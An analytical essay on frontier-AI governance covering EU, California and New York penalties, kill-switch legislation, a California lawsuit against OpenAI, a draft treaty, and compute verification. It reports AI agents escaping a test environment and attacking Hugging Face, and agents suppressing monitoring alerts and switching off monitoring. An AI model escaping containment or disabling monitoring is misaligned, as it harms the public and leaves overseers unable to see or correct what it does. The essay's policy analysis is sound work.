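| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | California has sued OpenAI, but under other laws |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Not yet in force |

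### What a fine costs a developer

The largest EU fine is 3% of annual sales, or about eleven days' worth. For a developer with annual sales of $40 billion, that is $1.2 billion. The €15 million figure matters only to companies with annual sales below €500 million.

The Act bases its maximum fine on turnover in the preceding financial year, which helps a fast-growing company. If a developer's sales triple from $20 billion to $60 billion, the largest possible fine is 3% of the $20 billion, or $600 million. The developer now takes in that much in less than four days.

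A fixed cap on fines is much weaker. A developer with $40 billion in annual sales takes in $1 million, California's maximum for one violation, in about 13 minutes, and New York's $3 million in under 40 minutes.

Suppose that skipping a required safety test puts this developer three months ahead of its rivals, and that the lead is worth $2 billion in profit. Even if the EU is certain to impose the full $1.2 billion fine, the developer still gains $800 million. If the chance of a fine is one in four, the expected penalty is only $300 million, and the fine would have to be $8 billion, or 20% of annual sales, to cancel the gain.

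The $2 billion figure is invented, and nobody outside a developer knows what a lead is worth to it. If this lead were worth $1 billion, an EU fine that was certain to be imposed would be enough to deter a breach. California's $1 million penalty would not be enough by itself at any plausible value. It mainly adds to the embarrassment of a breach, so by the removal test SB 53 still depends heavily on *r*.

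A small fine can even weaken a norm. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Israel where some parents collected their children late. Six introduced a small fine, and late collections roughly doubled. Parents seem to have felt they were now paying for the extra time, so they no longer felt guilty. When the centres dropped the fine, lateness stayed high. A developer that treats a fine as a licence fee could likewise feel less obliged to comply, and *r* would fall as *pF* rose.

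### Why stopping a model is different

A developer may decide that a breach is worth the fine. An order to withdraw a model lowers *g* because it stops the developer from selling that model. If our developer makes a fifth of its sales in the EU and all of those sales depend on one model, a year's exclusion costs it $8 billion in sales, compared with the $1.2 billion fine.

An order can also come before the harm, whereas a fine comes afterwards. No company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people.

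A European order covers only the European market. The developer could still sell the model elsewhere, or use it in California to build a successor. Only the government of the country where the staff and computers are could block that directly, and the United States has no general law that lets it do so. The authority Amodei proposes could block training and internal use as well as release.

The bipartisan bill in Congress that comes closest to doing this is the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a system after an incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives the penalties as up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A developer with $40 billion in annual sales takes in about $110 million a day. If the system earns more than $20 million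 a day in profit, the developer could pay the penalty and still make money. The power to stop a model differs from a fine only if somebody can force the shutdown, for instance by making the data centre cut off the computers or by jailing executives who defy a judge.

### Models that are still in testing

The laws are also poorly matched to where accidents have been happening. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, and one of the models running them was not yet on the market.

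Under SB 53, a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and the attack caused neither. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) traces this gap to the governor, who vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, and signed the narrower SB 53. OpenAI had opposed even the narrower law. After the attack, it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

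Europe has a similar dispute over whether the AI Act covered the attack. The Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption applies. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied in October that the Act does not apply during testing but does apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market. A court may have to decide who is right. Even if the official is right, a developer that tests carelessly has little to fear from the Act until a model escapes.

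The AI Kill Switch Act would repeat the mistake. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, but the bill covers only systems that a developer offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. A rule limited to products doesn't cover the period before release, when a dangerous model is new and its developer knows least about it.

### Europe's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

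The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office asked the largest companies how they use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor models already on the market.

On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

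Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported incidents as the Act requires, but Brussels still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. She called information requests the first step and said investigations could follow.

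Three months of questions is not slow for a new regulator with a complicated case. A penalty needs evidence that will survive an appeal, and the companies answered the first round of questions. But developers will judge *p* by what happens next. If the Commission takes no further action, developers will conclude that answering its questions is enough to satisfy it.

### California's lawsuit

California has gone further, though it needed older laws. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that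 the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

If the reply is accurate, other developers have had similar failures without anyone suing them, and each of them will expect a lower *p*.

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint states that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, investigators learned of about three times as many incidents as the public did. But Bonta's office says in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) that OpenAI has still not answered its detailed questions.

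The suit asks for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000. But courts can count violations differently. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, based largely on counting each misleading communication about its pelvic implants as a separate violation.

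Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations, which would reduce *g* directly, and binding orders to change how the company works. An order to isolate its test systems properly would do more to prevent another attack than any of these fines. But the case may take years, and OpenAI will have trained several new models by the time it ends.

### What a regulator needs

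Enforcing any of these laws requires people who understand frontier models. The AI Office has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a secure channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). But panel members only advise, and a regulator needs its own engineers who can tell a good test from a bad one. Governments have to compete for these engineers with the developers, which pay much more.

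The regulator also needs access to the company's internal information. An open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, several researchers and two members of the European Parliament complains that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. It asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The Commission already has a legal right to such access, which METR lacks at Anthropic, but has yet to show that it can use that right well.

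Evidence can disappear even if the company is honest. OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If they did, an inspector reading the company's logs would see only what the agents left there. Developers should therefore have to keep records of training and internal use on separate systems that their models cannot alter. Inspectors could read these records on the company's premises, so the government would not hold a store of trade secrets that thieves could target.

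Finally, a regulator needs politicians who will support it when a powerful company complains. Bonta sued even though AI investment, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, had helped move California's budget from deficit to surplus. Utah shows what can happen without such support. In February the White House called a Republican's frontier AI bill there "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill, which had passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state senate.

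### Congress and the states

The White House has been trying to stop states from regulating AI since December 2025, when Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it can put pressure on states to change their laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

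Congress could preempt the states by passing a national law that displaces state laws on the same matter. The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. The bill's original text would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those areas cover much of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act do.

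On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would make the bill a minimum standard, so stricter state laws would remain in force. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

The technology industry wants one national rule. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, argues that conflicting state requirements are costly, especially for small businesses. His group estimates that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

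Consistency is a reasonable aim, and a strong federal law could achieve it. A weak federal law that displaced state law would leave developers with fewer duties and fewer enforcers. But even the original FRONTIER Act would have kept laws that apply to every business, so a suit like Bonta's could probably still go ahead.

Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans to join them. They would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto by Trump. A federal law before 2029 therefore probably needs either Trump's consent or many Republicans willing to vote against him.

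### Objections to relying on law

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to obtain the regulation they want, a problem known as capture. In AI, one worry is that large developers will weaken the rules. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. Another worry, which Le Pogam raises about Amodei's principles, is that large developers will welcome strict rules because smaller rivals cannot afford to follow them.

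The evidence for weakening is better, since revenue thresholds spare small companies and none of the penalties above would trouble a large one. But lobbyists sometimes lose. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto an AI law, and he signed it. Having several enforcers also helps, because a company would have to win over the EU, California and New York separately. This is a good argument for federal law to set minimum requirements without stopping states from going further.

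A second objection is that developers will leave. In a debate covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Schruers warned that some services may withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult. Something like this has happened in Europe, where Meta held back some models in 2024 because of uncertainty about the rules. But leaving a large market is expensive. In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to go.

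Moving abroad also doesn't help a developer escape a rule that applies to everyone who sells in a market. It could help with a rule on training, which applies where the computers are. Data centres take years to build and need scarce chips, and governments can control chip exports, so a sudden departure is unlikely. A developer could still put its next data centre in a more lenient country.

Rules also go out of date quickly. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, objected to a proposed three-year ban on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI". If the computing power needed for a given level of ability halved every year, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take an eighth of that in three years, well below the threshold in SB 53. California's technology department must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, and the Commission can change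 the EU threshold without a new Act. Broad duties last longer than numerical thresholds, which is partly why Bonta could use a general law against unfair business practices when the state's new AI law did not fit.

Le Pogam also worries that officials with the power to shut down AI systems could threaten a company that criticised them or spare one they liked. In November Trump and his vice-president pressed Nvidia's directors to reinstate its chief executive, who had resigned in a spy scandal. An official with that power would have far more leverage over a developer than a president has over Nvidia's board.

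Courts provide some protection. Under the AI Act, a developer can respond before the Commission fines it, and EU judges can cancel or reduce the fine. The AI Kill Switch Act would make Homeland Security consult the Commerce Department and intelligence officials before issuing an order, but they all work for the same president. A better law would let Homeland Security stop a system for a few days in an emergency, then require it to persuade a judge that the shutdown should continue. Officials could still abuse this power, but one who wanted to punish a critic would soon have to show evidence of a danger.

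## What could bind states and developers that refuse to join?

A country can do little to enforce its laws against a developer abroad, or against a foreign government with its own AI project. Other states can put pressure on them through treaties, trade restrictions or force. Governments have used all three to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, with some success, but mostly against weaker countries. In frontier AI, the United States and China are the two strongest countries and also the two that most need restraining.

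### Why states keep treaties

States keep most of their treaties, even though no world police force makes them. In *On Compliance* (1993), the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argue that states negotiate treaties to suit their interests and then find it easier to follow the rules than to reconsider them every time. They attribute most breaches to ambiguous wording or a government's inability to comply, and few to deliberate cheating. A country that has promised to cut factory pollution, for example, may have no inspectors. They propose managing compliance through regular reporting, technical help and discussion of disputed cases.

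George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance is high mainly because most treaties require little. They measure a treaty's depth by how far states must depart from what they would have done anyway. Suppose a country with 100 missiles plans to scrap five old ones. It can comply fully with a treaty limit of 95 without changing its plans. A limit of 40 would require it to give up missiles it wants, and if its rival kept to 40, hiding a few extra missiles would give it an advantage. In the terms of the first section, *g* rises with depth, so *pF* has to rise as well.

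States also choose which treaties to join, so high compliance is hard to interpret. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that had accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain foreign payments were less likely to restrict them. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that these governments already differed from the rest, and that much of the apparent effect disappeared once she accounted for this.

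A limit on frontier AI would be deep for the United States and China, because both would have to give up something they badly want. Good reporting and technical help would not be enough to make them comply. The same limit would be shallow for most other countries, which have no frontier developer to restrain. They would struggle to find people who can trace chips or inspect a data centre, and the Chayeses' remedies would help with that. A treaty could combine those remedies with enforcement, as the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals does.

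### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a deep treaty in full in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could escape human control, and they want to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades. A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus, and a technical body under it would coordinate inspections.

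Members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for the most capable models and a hundredth of California's. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so training it again would be illegal. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would submit its code and data and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using older models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

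These limits work only if inspectors know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each member would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would spare nearly all hobbyists. At half its top speed, an H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, sixteen would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, and two years is too long for most violators.

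Better methods would shrink that margin. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, matching a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take a ninth as many, which the 16 chips could perform in 81 days. Members would therefore also ban research into more efficient training, training across many small sites, and better AI chips.

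The research ban is the most intrusive part of the treaty. Officials would interview researchers and track where they work, and American and Chinese auditors would work inside some organisations. The leading companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this feasible. But a handful of people trying a new approach on ordinary computers would be hard to catch.

### Holdouts and cheats

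An agreement between the United States and China alone might last only a couple of years before a developer elsewhere caught up. The draft would therefore generally bar members from selling AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-members. This is a serious threat because few companies supply these goods. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a lithography machine needed to make them. Members could keep using and making chips under supervision. A developer that moved to a non-member country would struggle to buy chips there, and if it rented them from a member country, inspectors would monitor how it used them.

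Under the draft, a member accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The council could then order closer monitoring, make the member give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could sabotage it by hacking, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and could not take territory or overthrow a government. The draft justifies such attacks as self-defence under the United Nations Charter. Many lawyers would disagree, since the Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

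These measures would work much better against a small country than against the two founders, the United States and China. A surprise inspection requires consensus on the council, so either founder could block an inspection of its own sites, much as the Soviet Union could use its Security Council veto under the Biological Weapons Convention. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's stronger rule, a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it, but no member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years.

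Scher and colleagues' treaty partly makes up for this by giving both founders all the inspection data and leaving each free to spy on the other. If one founder cheated, though, the other could do little except race or attack. The treaty would hold between them only if both preferred mutual restraint to a race, as players do in a stag hunt.

The authors acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. They also acknowledge that inspections could leak secrets, that the United States would give up its lead, and that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. They accept the risk of abuse because they think the present course is worse, with perhaps one to ten people ending up in control of superintelligence. They add that their many precedents from arms control show that such rules are possible, but not that they would work for AI.

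One of the draft's assumptions is already outdated. In August 2025, it assumed that existing models could not obviously do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence, so controlling training was enough. By the autumn of 2026, METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that AI use explained most of the acceleration in Anthropic's research. A treaty signed now would also have to limit what people do with existing models. The draft warns that monitoring this would be harder and might become impossible.

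### What inspectors could check

Inspections could begin with existing technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that governments could probably verify many kinds of agreement even if they needed to very soon, provided they let inspectors in. Most of the more sophisticated methods need years of development.

| What to check | Possible now or soon, with access | Needs more development |
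|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Inspectors count them and install cameras | Chips that report their own location and resist tampering |
| Whether a data centre is training a large model | Limits on how much data groups of chips can exchange | Secure processors attached to the chips; a data centre both sides trust, where inspectors rerun sample jobs |
| Whether a tested model is the one in use | Basic versions of software that runs only code both sides approve | Protection against a state's best hackers; better tests |
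| Whether people are hiding something | Interviews and rewards or protection for whistleblowers | An AI inspector that both sides trust |

A chip could prove its rough location by answering messages from servers around the world. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip takes less than two milliseconds, the chip must be less than 300 km away. But the server identifies the chip by a secret key stored on the chip, and anyone who extracted that key could have another device answer from Singapore while the chip worked elsewhere.

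The limits on data are promising because they need only minor changes to existing equipment. When many chips train a model together, they constantly exchange large updates, whereas a model answering questions sends out only text. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but only a slow one to the outside. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at 2 bytes per parameter, each update would be 200 gigabytes. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, sending one update would take about 27 minutes, and sending 50,000 would take two and a half years.

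Someone cheating could reduce the delay by compressing the updates or sending them less often. This is one reason the draft treaty bans research into training across many sites. Scher and Thiergart also worry that several data centres with about 5,000 chips each could combine to train a large model. Inspectors would therefore have to watch medium-sized sites as well as the giant ones visible to satellites.

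Of the methods still in development, they are most hopeful about secure processors that monitor a chip's activity and record samples of its memory. In November 2024, they thought one version could be ready in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues were not aware of significant progress on building such controls into chips and still expected robust versions to take two to five years. Governments that want the option of a treaty in 2028 should already be funding this work, whether or not they expect to sign one.

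### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states could restrain each other without a treaty, through what it calls "mutual assured AI malfunction". The paper is by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state close to dominating the world through AI would threaten its rivals' survival, so the rivals would sabotage its project. They could start with spying and covert hacking that spoils training runs, then attack power supplies and finally bomb the data centres. If every state expected this, none would try to dominate. The paper argues that the great powers are already in roughly this position.

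The threat would have to be very reliable. Suppose a project costs 20 and is worth 100 if it succeeds. The government goes ahead if it expects more than a 20% chance of success, so to deter it, its rivals must stop the project at least 80% of the time. If they have a 90% chance of noticing it in time and an 80% chance of disabling it once they do, they stop it only 72% of the time. The project is then worth 28 − 20 = 8 on average, and the government goes ahead. The risk of war would lower that figure, but it would also make the rivals less willing to attack.

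Rivals would also need to know when to attack. A nuclear attack is obvious, but AI improves in small steps, and no single step may seem worth a war. Progress is also hard to see from outside. In 2025 the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold called this deterrence's observability problem. Satellite images can reveal a data centre and help analysts estimate its power use, but they can't show whether the researchers have just found a better algorithm. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could only roughly estimate how fast the company was accelerating. A spy agency with less information might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

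Escalation is the most serious problem, because a missile strike on an American or Chinese data centre would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power. Hacking is less provocative, but a developer can restore a damaged training run from a backup, and a developer that fears sabotage has a reason to hide its work and move faster.

Earlier attacks on nuclear programmes mostly just delayed them. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Iraq then pursued a larger and more secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them and later installed many more.

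Hendrycks and his co-authors recognise the danger of miscalculation. They want governments to tell each other which projects they would attack, put data centres far from cities and accept some inspections. These changes are sensible, but with agreed limits and inspectors, deterrence would start to resemble the draft treaty. Deterrence is more convincing as a last resort for enforcing an agreement than as a substitute for one.

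### Export controls and smuggling

Refusing to sell chips is a gentler way to stop a project, and the United States has tried it on China since October 2022. The controls have hurt Chinese developers. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. But many chips still get through. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export, or try to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia chips.

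Leaks on this scale might be tolerable for a policy that aims to keep China a year or two behind, but they would defeat a ban on training. At the speeds given in the draft treaty, 1,000 H100s could reach its limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days. That many chips is less than 1% of the median estimate for a single year's smuggling. Under a treaty, China would help find smuggled chips instead of welcoming them, as it does under the American controls. But if it secretly wanted to cheat, it could search less thoroughly.

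Chinese companies can also rent advanced chips abroad instead of smuggling them. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department restricted this remote access and increased its scrutiny of exports to several other countries, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Mint also reports that the United States is investigating an executive with ties to Megaspeed International for suspected smuggling. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had publicly blamed the Commerce Department for not putting the company on a trade blacklist. Whatever the investigators find, the dispute shows how much export controls depend on the officials who apply them.

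In the long run, denying a country chips encourages it to make its own. The best Nvidia chip that China may buy with a licence is the H200, which is not Nvidia's most advanced. Chinese companies have ordered few H200s while they try to build a domestic supply, according to Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thinks they are probably many years behind, though he has a political interest in saying so. If they catch up, a threat to withhold American and Taiwanese chips will no longer deter China, or any country China supplies.

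### What nuclear non-proliferation shows

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today nine have them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, let the five countries that had already tested a bomb keep their weapons. The other members promised not to build any and accepted inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The draft AI treaty has a similar bargain, with supervised chips in place of supervised reactors.

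Countries gave up nuclear weapons programmes for different reasons. Sweden ended its programme after concluding that a bomb would cost too much and might make the country less safe. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under pressure from the United States, which protected them. South Africa dismantled six finished bombs before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991.

Sanctions may have helped more than their record suggests. Nicholas Miller argued in 2014 that once the American threat of sanctions became credible in the late 1970s, countries that depended on the United States mostly didn't start nuclear weapons programmes. Those that went ahead had less to lose, so the sanctions imposed on them usually failed. Counting only these cases leaves out any countries that the threat deterred.

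North Korea is the best-known failure of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It joined in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. It left in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. Years of sanctions have not persuaded it to disarm, partly because China, its main trading partner, was more afraid of the North Korean government collapsing than of its nuclear weapons.

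North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon almost four years after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country that left an AI treaty might give others much less warning. A data centre with 100,000 H100s, already built in that country, could do 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. That is 100 times the draft treaty's limit, though a run of that size would not necessarily produce superintelligence. Scher and colleagues considered having the world's AI chips destroyed, which might lengthen the warning to a decade or more. They decided against it because people would lose the benefits of existing AI, and they believe good monitoring and a readiness to intervene would be enough.

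The nuclear record is good evidence that the United States and China could together hold back most other countries, but weaker evidence that they would restrain themselves, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the strongest powers keep their weapons. Treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer comparison for self-restraint. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and each side could station inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned missile and withdrew in 2019. Inspection worked while both governments wanted the treaty, but nobody could force them to keep it when they no longer wanted it.

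### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

So far the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of accidents. The South China Morning Post (2026) traces their formal dialogue to Trump's visit to China in May. In September, Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the talks left out chip export controls.

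Xi visited Washington later that week. The White House then announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American version beside one from China's State Council, which uses almost the same words. The main difference is that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Neither passage sets limits on AI or provides for inspections or penalties.

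Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue and held its first session in September, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The next session was due by the end of November. Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). That would be a useful start, since inspectors from two countries cannot enforce a capability threshold unless they agree on how to test for it. Scher and colleagues also propose starting with transparency and confidence-building and working up to their full treaty.

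If runaway American AI agents shut down a Chinese hospital, a quick call over even a simple warning channel might stop Beijing from treating it as an attack. But a government can only warn of incidents it knows about. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo points out that both countries would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to share. In mid-November, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

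Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. According to Bessent, they agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. The promise would probably change little, since few generals want to hand such decisions to a machine. Bessent didn't describe any way to check whether the two countries keep it.

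He also said the agreement would not slow the race. In The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026), he calls American developers' lead a shield against foreign AI and says they must keep it. A government that thinks this way has little reason to sign a treaty that would freeze its developers' progress. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel covered by VOA that September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

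China sounds keener on common rules. Its foreign minister, Wang Yi, called in October for China and the United States to discuss worldwide standards, as Global Times' *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports. Its foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main forum, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). The leader would lose more than the country behind it from a limit that stopped everyone where they stood, so China gives up little by supporting common rules until somebody proposes inspecting Chinese data centres.

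Britain has reportedly been seeking a wider compact on AI among the G20, which it is due to chair in 2027. The group includes the United States, China and the European Union, so a compact could reach far more of the industry than a bilateral deal. But G20 leaders' declarations are not legally binding, and the group has no inspectors to check on its members. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, is not a member.

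## What does the public want, and how informed are its views?

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, and large majorities in both parties want safety rules for it. Many of the same people also want the United States to stay ahead of China. Campaigners who want the federal government to slow AI developers cite these majorities, but polls are weaker evidence if people haven't thought much about the question or heard about the downsides of a slowdown.

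### Eight polls on the pace of AI

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls, in which between 55% and 77% of respondents said AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. The table adds three other 2026 polls, from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

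| Pollster and dates | What it asked | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | Should AI companies stop or slow down developing powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace, or move faster? | 1,202 adults | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% current pace, 5% faster |
| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | 1,381 registered voters | 71% too quickly, 21% about right, 1% too slowly |
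| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Is AI technology in the US "developing too fast", not fast enough, or about right? | 2,140 adults | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% not fast enough |
| Pew, 17–23 February | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | US adults | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| Fox News, 23–26 January | Is "the use of artificial intelligence" in the US moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 1,005 registered voters | 59% too quickly, 33% about right, 6% too slowly |
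| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | What should US companies do about "the speed of A.I. research and development"? | 2,051 adults | 12% stop, 43% slow down, 37% current pace, 7% speed up |
| Reuters/Ipsos, four days to 20 September | Would slowing AI development be a good or a bad thing? | 1,277 adults | 55% good, 13% bad, the rest unsure or no answer |
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September | Should the US pause AI development to reduce the risks, or continue? | 2,064 adults | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |

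Chance alone can't explain the 22-point gap between the Quinnipiac and CBS polls, which were about a week apart. Their margins of sampling error are 3.5 and 2.5 points, which combine to √(3.5² + 2.5²), or 4.3 points.

Most of the gap comes from people who chose "stop". They made up 30% in Quinnipiac's poll and 12% in CBS's, while the shares for "slow down" were almost the same. In Quinnipiac's question, a stop would last only until somebody could evaluate the systems' safety, and keeping the current pace meant going ahead without that evaluation. CBS gave no reason for stopping and no end date. Quinnipiac also asked about "powerful AI systems", which sounds more alarming than CBS's "research and development".

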